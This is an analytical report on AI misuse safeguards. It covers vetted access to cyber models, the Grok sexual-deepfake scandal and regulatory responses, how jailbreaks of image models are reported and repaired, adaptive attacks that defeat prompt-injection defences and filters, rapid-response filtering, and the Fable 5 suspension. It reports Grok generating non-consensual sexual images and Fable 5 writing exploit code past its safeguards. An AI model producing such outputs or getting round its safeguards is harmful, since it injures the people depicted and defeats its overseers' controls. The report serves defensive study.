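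OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company set up in August 2026 in Daybreak, its programme for such defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests on the public service. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse less often.

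OpenAI compared these levels of access on requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with the public safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the previous specialised model. Removing the filters for Blue users made almost no difference on this test because the model's training still led it to refuse. Blue may help more with everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover. For the most sensitive tasks, though, a developer may have to train a separate model for approved users, and anyone who steals an approved account then gets a model that rarely refuses.

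This makes the checks on users more important. OpenAI verifies users' identities, requires them to make legal declarations, restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. From 1 September it also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. These checks don't prevent an approved person from misusing the model, but they make misuse easier to detect and trace.

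OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

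OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). This is milder than banning them, because a user flagged by mistake loses some legitimate answers but keeps the rest of the service.

Vetting users is less helpful for editing photographs of people than for security testing. A security tester can show that a client has authorised the work, but checking an uploader's identity does not show whether the person in the photograph has agreed to a sexual edit.

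### Grok in January 2026

In late 2025 Grok had its own website and app, and an account on the social network X that answered requests in public posts. On 24 December Elon Musk, who owns both X and Grok's developer xAI, announced that X users could now edit pictures with Grok. The feature let them alter other people's pictures without permission, according to *Live Coverage*, a timeline of the events (Dupré, 2026). By the end of the month many users were asking Grok to undress women and girls in real photographs, and its account was posting the results publicly.

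The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's output from 5 to 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, according to *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* (Thubron, 2026). *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the total at at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

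Musk first responded with a laughing emoji. On 3 January he said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but this left the function available.

On 9 January, Grok's account on X began telling non-subscribers that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* (Gold, 2026) found that this limit covered only requests in public posts. Anyone on X could still use the "edit image" button, and Grok's own website and app still generated images for free. Thubron suggests that X wanted to get the images out of its public feed quickly. That would have helped victims somewhat, since strangers would see fewer of the images, but it did not stop people from making and sharing them.

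On 14 January, X announced stronger measures, saying it had stopped Grok's account on X worldwide from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. It said X and xAI would also block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. Dupré cites reports from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that, the next day, Grok's separate app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people, including in the UK.

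#### What journalists still found

Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters then tried dozens of prompts. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the reporters told it that the people pictured had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new safeguards blocked some of the most obvious requests but that users could get round them with inventive wording.

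In June, Wired found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This finding alone doesn't prove that the limits on generation had failed, because hosting a picture is a different failure from generating one. Mindgard's success with Grok a month later is better evidence that those limits were incomplete.

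#### How regulators responded

India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about the images. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes, and a spokesman for the European Commission called the images illegal, according to Fortune (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access around 11 January. Dupré and Engadget say the two countries banned X, while other reports say they banned only Grok. Indonesia later lifted its ban. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok kept operating in the US with little government intervention in the first weeks. California later opened an investigation.

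The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January. It couldn't investigate how people made illegal images with the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. X's first restriction had a similar gap. Ofcom said the developer, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service, and later stopped users with UK IP addresses from using its image tools to generate, view or share pornographic content. By October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law.

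On 2 December an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. It also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A developer can break the rule by leaving out safeguards, even if it never intended the system to make such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026).

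The EU may already have had enough power to act under its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that enforcing this law firmly may matter more than adding a new one. The Commission was still investigating X when she wrote.

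#### Missing safeguards and an incomplete restriction

Grok complied with plain requests to undress real people, so most of this was not jailbreaking. Some users started with a milder request and reached nudity in stages, which is closer to bypassing a safeguard, but the rate of thousands of images an hour suggests that most users faced few safeguards.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Gold reports that Musk had complained in a meeting about the limits on Grok's image generator, and that three key members of xAI's safety staff left in the weeks before the images spread. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that the company had removed the safeguards or never built them. Some of her evidence consists of allegations in lawsuits. xAI said the problem was isolated lapses that it was urgently fixing,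 which is hard to reconcile with more than a million images.

After 14 January, Grok had safeguards against some of these requests, so users who got round them with inventive wording were jailbreaking it. Like other developers, xAI then had the problem of stopping reworded requests. In the first two weeks, it could have stopped much of the abuse by switching off edits to pictures of people.

The subscriber limit failed in part because it closed one of several routes to the same function. An operator should list these routes before it announces a restriction, then test each one from an ordinary account. If they all use the same image model, blocking the function on the server that runs the model is safer than blocking it in each button, website and app. Closing every free route would have reduced the number of people who could make the images, but subscribers would still have had the function.

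### Advice for small operators

Researchers at Florida International University recommend that businesses using AI tools limit access. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes how Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia tested pictures with optimised pixels on models including BLIP-2, a vision-language model that researchers and developers use. The altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. In one case, a model explained how to run a red light without getting a ticket.

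In June 2026 Amini advised businesses to restrict who can use their AI systems, limit the sensitive information they give those systems, and check the systems' built-in security before deploying them. He said small models, which small businesses often use for tasks such as accounting and customer service, are particularly vulnerable.

The experiment supports the warning better than the advice about access, because the researchers tested pictures, not access limits. "Nearly doubled" could also describe a rise from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent, which would call for very different responses. BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

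Still, restricting access is sensible for an internal tool, such as one that reads invoices. If only ten employees can use it, a stranger can't upload an altered picture directly. But an employee may upload an altered invoice from a stranger and become the victim of a prompt injection. Limiting who can use a customer-service chatbot would defeat its purpose, but its operator could switch off image uploads and ask customers to describe the problem in words.

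### Why nobody can recall open weights

Closing one service leaves other copies of an open-weight model running. Each copy is a file on the user's own computer and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't refuse a login, ban an account or count jailbreak attempts.

Taking down a model's official download page stops only new downloads from that page. People who already have the model can keep it and share it, and the developer may not know who they are. Publishing a safer version doesn't change the old copies, and people who want forbidden answers have a good reason to keep the old version.

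Shevlane describes several ways to keep some control over a model that runs on users' own machines. A developer can require a software key that expires, or encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. The developer can also make the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining ruins it. Shevlane calls controlling a model this way "an uphill struggle" because people have more freedom to tamper with software on their own computers. These measures also have to be in place before release, so they can't protect copies people have already downloaded without them.

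A developer can therefore fully control access only before publishing a model. In 2019 OpenAI published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first, because it expected them to be less useful for purposes such as writing fake news. Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks. If a dangerous use emerges only after the full model is public, the developer cannot undo the release.

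Governments can still act on products built with downloaded models. When the EU's ban took effect, the Commission told Google and Apple to check their app stores for forbidden apps, and Google to check its search engine too, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Removing an app keeps it from many people who would never install a model themselves, but has no effect on someone who already runs the model at home.

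### Costs to legitimate users and gains in traceability

Identity checks and payment make it easier to find out who misused a service. Thubron presents this as the presumed reason for X's subscriber limit, since X has subscribers' names and card details, and people who can be identified might behave better. But identifying customers deters misuse only if they expect someone to act on that information. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that the limit turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

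Payment is also a weaker check than the one OpenAI uses for Daybreak. A card number may identify who paid, but not why they want the function. OpenAI asks applicants what they intend to do, limits them to approved uses and monitors for violations. Security researchers therefore have to accept that the company can monitor work that may involve unfixed flaws in their clients' systems. Shevlane notes that a developer can design monitoring to protect privacy, but this still requires trusting the developer to do it.

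Each restriction also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Charging excludes those who can't afford it, and identity checks exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A country-wide ban cuts off everyone in the country, including people who used Grok only to translate a letter. Storing identity documents also creates a risk of theft.

These drawbacks are easier to justify for a narrow function, such as exploiting software flaws, that can do severe damage and whose legitimate users can show why they need it. But millions of people upload pictures for ordinary reasons, and checking all their identities would mean collecting a great deal of personal data to deter a few attackers. An operator can instead leave image uploads open and require approval only for a specific sensitive use, such as describing faces for blind users.

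Vetting users or charging them for access is the wrong way to restrict an output that no user has a good reason to want. xAI should have blocked all users, including the customers whose names and card details it already had, from editing images to undress strangers.

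## Why a lasting repair is hard to ship to a running model

An operator can switch off an image function within minutes, but people who used it for harmless purposes will want it back. Before restoring it, the developer needs a repair that still works after attackers have had time to study it. Such a repair is hard to make because a trained model lacks much of what lets companies routinely repair ordinary software.

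### Software bugs and jailbreaks compared

Suppose a photo-sharing website has a bug that lets anyone open a private album by changing the number in the web address. An engineer finds the line of code that fetches albums and adds a check that the visitor has permission to see the album. They also write an automatic test that tries to open someone else's private album. The old code fails the test and the new code passes. The check works the same way for every album, and the rest of the site behaves as before.

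A developer can't change only the faulty part of a VLM, because the same weights produce both forbidden and ordinary answers. Training adjusts a huge number of weights at once to fit a set of examples. The developer can tell only from the model's later behaviour whether it learned the intended rule or a shortcut, such as relying on the opening words of VLGuard's questions.

Testing can't prove that the repair works either. The engineer can infer from the new check that every album on the site is protected, but a jailbreak test covers only the wordings and pictures that someone tried. If a developer makes 300 attempts on a repaired model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, 300 attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and an attacker who made another 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.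 Real attackers may do better, since they look for inputs that the developer did not test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An experiment can at most show that strong attempts to break the defence failed.

A developer has to decide which outputs are violations before it can train a model or a filter to prevent them, and this can be unclear. In *RISE*, White Circle's preprint on image generators, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) sorted about 1,300 pictures into explicit violations, borderline cases, and weak or no violations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the annotators' agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, but between 0.24 and 0.38 for violence, self-injury, hate and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 also did worse in those four categories,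 failing on an estimated 7.4 to 31.0 per cent of prompts, compared with 3.3 per cent for nudity.

A repair can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the fault. Training on VLGuard alone made LLaVA refuse more than half of a set of harmless questions. A filter update doesn't change the model, but it can still affect harmless users. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on a Google forum, a user who works in the lingerie trade complained that Google's image generator had suddenly started rejecting ordinary product pictures. The user reported in a follow-up, *Nano Banana Pro*, that the blocking had continued for weeks. The posts don't establish that Google had changed a filter, but a stricter filter would affect a business that depends on the model in the same way.

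### From report to rollout

A repair usually starts when someone reports the bypass, and this step alone can take weeks. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a bypass that produced sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February, so OpenAI had about three weeks before the bypass became public. OpenAI later said it had fixed a fault of this kind. But in June the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

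Mindgard's researchers reported the altered prompt to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that White Circle passed its results to some laboratories through shared contacts. Researchers without such contacts cannot use this route.

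The developer's engineers then have to reproduce the fault. White Circle's best attack strategies produced confirmed violations from GPT-Image-2 on 3.27 per cent of prompts. At that rate, an engineer who tried 20 such prompts, with three images for each, would have about an even chance of seeing no violation. A report that contains one reliable prompt is easier to confirm than a report of a general weakness.

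Engineers also have to find out which safeguards failed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about policy, checks the text and pictures that go into the generator and the picture that comes out. A forbidden picture that reaches a user has therefore passed several checks, and engineers could try to repair any of them.

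Developers need to count failures before and after a change to know whether it helps. People can't label every picture, so developers rely on automatic judges, and a poor judge can make a bad repair look good. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found only 5 to 24 per cent of the violations that human annotators had confirmed in pictures from four commercial image generators. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed written criteria, and it found 70 to 91 per cent of the violations, but between a third and a half of the pictures it flagged were not violations.

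The next step is to collect training data. A model or filter trained only on the reported example may learn to recognise only that example, so the developer needs many variations, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Someone also has to look at the resulting images. The Mindgard researcher who found the altered prompt said the pictures had left him "shaken, and in tears", so a company can't simply assign more staff to label such material quickly.

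The developer can then retrain the model or update a filter. Retraining takes longer to check because the new weights affect everything the model does. A filter update is often the natural choice for sexual images, where filters already provide most of the protection. In OpenAI's test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new image models, the safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent of prompts designed to produce sexual content, and 10.4 per cent led to a safe picture. For hateful content, the safeguards blocked 11.9 per cent of prompts, and 87.7 per cent led to a safe picture.

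The quickest way to update a filter is to lower the threshold at which it blocks. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this by putting OpenAI's moderation filter around an open-weight image generator. At a lenient setting, two older attack methods succeeded with 8.3 and 13.0 per cent of images. At a strict setting with the same generator, neither succeeded. But a new search against the strict setting found attacks that worked for almost 3 per cent of prompts. A lower threshold therefore gives a developer some time, but it also blocks more harmless pictures.

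Before releasing a jailbreak repair, the developer should run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before. These include old attacks, ordinary tasks and harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. The developer may have to repeat the tests for each model and each product that uses it, because an app and a developer interface can have different filters.

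Even a good repair may not reach everyone. In 2026, DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023, was still available through OpenAI's public interface, and White Circle's attack on it produced nudity for 13.3 per cent of prompts. An integrator that stays on an old version doesn't benefit from the training of a newer one, and users of open-weight models get updates only if they install them.

### A security notice without a patch

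Security notices are also less useful for jailbreaks than for software bugs. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors, publishes notes for customers on flaws and how to remove them. On 25 April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Two researchers had each reported a text jailbreak that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those. Both could make the services produce instructions about drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malicious software.

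The center rated the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but added that their presence in so many services increased the risk. The low rating makes sense by software security standards, since neither jailbreak lets an attacker take over a computer or read another customer's data. It is a weaker guide to future risk, because the same jailbreak does more harm on a more capable model.

The "Solution" section of a software notice normally lists the version that fixes the flaw. In this notice, the section is a single sentence saying that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It doesn't list a patch or version, or describe the changes. Integrators therefore had nothing to install and no version number to check against their own, and could only find out whether the jailbreak still worked by trying it.

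The vendors' replies in the note don't help much either. The center listed seven companies, most of which it had notified on 6 March, seven weeks before publication. When it last revised the note, on 29 April, only DeepSeek had provided a statement. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protection. The note marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although its main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Other companies may have changed their services without providing a statement, but customers can't tell from the note.

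Under the OASIS framework, "altered services" could count as either a vendor fix or only a mitigation. Reworded prompts often get past new safeguards, so a customer should assume the change is only a mitigation unless the vendor publishes evidence of a fix.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers had not tested most published defences against such attacks. The developers had instead used fixed lists of old jailbreaks or general attack software not adjusted to the defence.

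The researchers chose 12 defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Three of their methods were automatic. One used the model's internal calculations to improve an attack, another trained a language model to write better attacks by reinforcement learning, and the third evolved attacks through repeated mutation and selection. The fourth method was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The researchers judged success by the definitions in each defence's original tests, so the success rates in the table are not directly comparable.

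| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | Spotlighting over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching over 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%; StruQ 100%; MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI over 90%; PromptGuard over 90%; Model Armor over 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON 95%; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

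The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. Fixed attacks, for example, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Keeping a defence secret did not help much. The attack on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker did not know how MELON worked. Against a selected set of defences, the evolved attacks succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

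These results are a strong reason to distrust a repair that a developer has tested only on the reported jailbreak, but they have limits. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten defences deal with prompt injection, where the model must distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, and the experiments used text rather than images. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with large amounts of computing power, and they gave the automatic attack on filters access to the filter's confidence score. A hosted service can hide that score and limit the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, but an operator also needs to know how much work an attacker must do.

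Some defences take attackers far more work to break than others. In Anthropic's tests of its probe and classifier, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. None of the 12 defences in the table combines several filters to check requests and answers together, as this system does. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. *Defense-to-Attack* (Zhao, Zheng and Ma, 2025) found that building a weak defence into the attack made jailbreaks of VLMs more effective.

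### When a newer version fails more often

A new version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the last, even though developers often include repairs in new versions and customers may expect each one to be safer. After finishing its original tests, White Circle ran its attack on Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Each failed more than twice as often as its predecessor, according to figures EURweb reported.

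OpenAI's own test of Flare suggests the opposite. Its engineers ran a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how often such an image would have reached the user.

| Test | Older OpenAI version | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare |
|---|---|---|
| White Circle: nudity, with an automated search for attacks | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI: sexual content, fixed prompts | 2.07% | 1.04% |
| OpenAI: all categories, fixed prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% |

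OpenAI concludes that its new models generally perform as well as the old one or better, but the evidence for an improvement is slight. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, on which the older version would have shown four forbidden images and Flare two. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in how many forbidden images the models showed was statistically significant, and that the findings apply only to these prompts and settings.

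White Circle's figures also need some caution. As an AI security company, it has a commercial interest in showing that developers' own safeguards fail. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent tests, which could bring work to companies like his. Members of the research team labelled the pictures themselves. The 3.3 per cent figure comes from at most 500 prompts. If Flare faced a test of the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 3.3 and 7.8 per cent. But the result also depends on which attack strategies the search finds, so a lucky search on one model could account for part of the difference.

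Both companies' results could be correct. Flare's safeguards may be slightly better on the kinds of prompt in OpenAI's set and weaker against attacks developed for the new model. A fixed set is good for detecting whether an old fault has returned. White Circle's approach is better for estimating what a determined attacker can do, because its search adapts to the model being tested. During the search, 1.52 per cent of prompts succeeded on GPT-Image-2, and the rate rose to 3.27 per cent once the software concentrated on the best strategies it had found.

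A repair may weaken in a new version of a model for several reasons. A filter trained on the old model's pictures may be less accurate on the new model's, and refusals may not survive further training, as happened when Vicuna became LLaVA. Attackers can also reuse what they have learned, and White Circle's researchers found that strategies from one search could give a later search on another model a head start. Neither company has shown which of these reasons, if any, applies to Flare or Nano Banana 2.1.

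Flare, a newer model, failed less often than DALL·E 3 but more often than its own immediate predecessor. Three earlier attack methods produced no confirmed nudity when White Circle tried them on DALL·E 3. This may be partly because OpenAI had blocked them, but White Circle also found that earlier researchers had often used automatic judges that counted harmless pictures as successes.

Customers have little else to go on when they compare versions. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) says it is unclear whether safety keeps pace with ability, in large part because evaluations cover only one type of input or one type of threat. Until there is a common test, integrators should run their own set of attacks and harmless requests on a new version before switching, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

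### Rapid response

If no repair lasts, a developer can try to make each one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type after seeing only a few examples. This is probably the best answer to the argument that jailbreaks can't be repaired, because it doesn't require a defence that works against every future attack.

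The most successful version works in four steps:

1. The developer finds an example of a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model writes variations of it that ask for other forbidden things. In the experiments it made up to 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer fine-tunes an input filter on these variations together with ordinary users' requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the share of refused requests about the same as before.

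Peng and colleagues tested this with six types of jailbreak on three language models, including GPT-4o. An automatic judge decided whether each attack had succeeded. After the filter had seen one example of each type, the attack success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new attacks of the same type and by 93.6 per cent for held-back variants. The variants included changes an attacker might make, such as a different code or an added instruction.

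When the researchers trained the filter only on the original examples, repeated many times, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average. Training on the full set of generated variations reduced the rate to about 1.3 per cent. Simpler updates were less reliable. Blocking text patterns worked well on attacks like the observed ones but much less well on the variants, and a developer who blocks the wording in a news report may see a similar result. Additional examples did little to improve a rewritten defensive prompt.

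A persistent attacker can still succeed after a 93.6 per cent reduction in the attack success rate. A variant that worked half the time before the update would work 3.2 per cent of the time afterwards, so someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. Rapid response therefore works best when combined with attempt limits and account bans.

The researchers prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may learn to exploit it. The failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which were all trained on known attacks, suggest that this is a serious risk. But those defences stayed fixed while Nasr and colleagues attacked them, whereas a developer using rapid response would update the filter again. Rapid response therefore works only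 if the developer can find and block new attacks faster than attackers can produce them, which neither experiment measured.

The effect on harmless users is also uncertain. Refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. But those requests had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so they probably included few harmless ones that look dangerous, and the updated filter had trained on requests from the same collection. Anthropic's filter for the reported Fable 5 bypass, a commercial example of the same general approach, did reject more harmless programming tasks.

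Peng and colleagues used only text, so their results don't show that rapid response works for images. For text rendered in pictures, a developer could generate the same words in many visual styles. However, models that had learned to refuse such pictures in one style often failed in others. For split requests, the developer would need new combinations of pictures and words. For optimised pixels, the developer would need to generate new altered images and check that the filter recognised more than one pattern.

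Some developers of image generators already do something similar. OpenAI retrains its safety model on feedback and has improved its monitoring of requests and images, but its system card doesn't report how much an update reduced any particular attack or its variants. Small changes of wording got past the safeguards that OpenAI added after Mindgard's report. But OpenAI has not said how it built those safeguards, so this doesn't show that rapid response as Peng and colleagues designed it would have failed.

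Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers after sending them, for example with a check too slow to run during the conversation. This assumption is realistic for many text answers and for nudity. Detection is harder when the harm depends on facts the developer can't see, such as whether the person in a picture consented.

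The first users to find a jailbreak get their answers before the developer updates the filter. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm. A sexual image of a real person can hurt that person as soon as someone shares it, and an update a day later doesn't remove the copies already shared. When a single output can do that much harm, the developer has to disable the function while it prepares the update.

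## When withdrawal is called the only fix: the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, its newest public model, three days after release. The order followed a reported jailbreak in which researchers got Fable 5 to find security weaknesses in code, a task its safeguards often block. The jailbreak concerned software rather than images, but the case still matters for vision-language models because Anthropic later published enough detail to examine whether withdrawal was necessary.

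### The argument for withdrawal

Anyone who calls withdrawal the only fix for a jailbreak relies on five claims:

1. The bypass is real, so people can use it to get answers that the safeguards should block.
2. Those answers enable serious harm that people could not do with other tools.
3. Neither a repair nor a milder restriction can be ready in time.
4. The operator can withdraw the model, and doing so prevents the harm.
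5. Withdrawal costs less than the harm it prevents.

A simple comparison connects the claims about harm and cost. Let h be the daily harm that people would do with the bypass, and a the daily harm that the same people would do with other tools if they lost the model. Let w be the share of the difference that a restriction prevents, and c the restriction's daily cost to everyone else. The restriction is worthwhile when

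w(h − a) > c.

If other tools are just as useful to an attacker, h − a is zero, and even a minor restriction is not worth imposing. Otherwise, the operator should choose the restriction with the largest value of w(h − a) − c. Suppose full withdrawal prevents all the extra harm and has a c of 10, while blocking one kind of request prevents 90 per cent of it and has a c of 1. If the extra harm is 20, the narrow block is better, with a net benefit of 17 compared with 10 for withdrawal. If the extra harm is 200, withdrawal is better, with a net benefit of 190 compared with 179. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a more dangerous bypass can justify a broader restriction.

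### From launch to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity work.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.
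- **26 June.** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

The report that prompted the order came from researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the matter with US officials. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, an Amazon spokesman said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

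### The government's stated reasons

The order cited national security authorities, but the letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities had alarmed the administration.

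On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that weeks of talks had brought "significant progress". He also noted the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. The letter helps explain why the government began to restore access, but not why it thought the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify removing the model.

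The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. These powers restrict who may receive a technology, which explains why an order about a jailbreak distinguished between users by nationality, even though an attacker's nationality has no effect on whether a jailbreak works.

ITPro also notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after public disputes over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history is some reason to ask whether the order was only about the jailbreak, but it does not show that the security concern was insincere.

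### Was the bypass real?

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic at first called the technique a "potential" jailbreak and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Company officials told the administration that the technique did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By 30 June Anthropic was calling it a minor bypass.

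As a precaution, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon technique unlocked a task inside the margin, but not the dangerous tasks that the margin guards against.

That seems right for finding simple vulnerabilities, but less so for the exploit. In a later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic put developing exploits under "high-risk dual use", with no exception for easy ones, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's demonstration therefore seems to have produced something that Anthropic meant to block, even if the code gave attackers nothing new.

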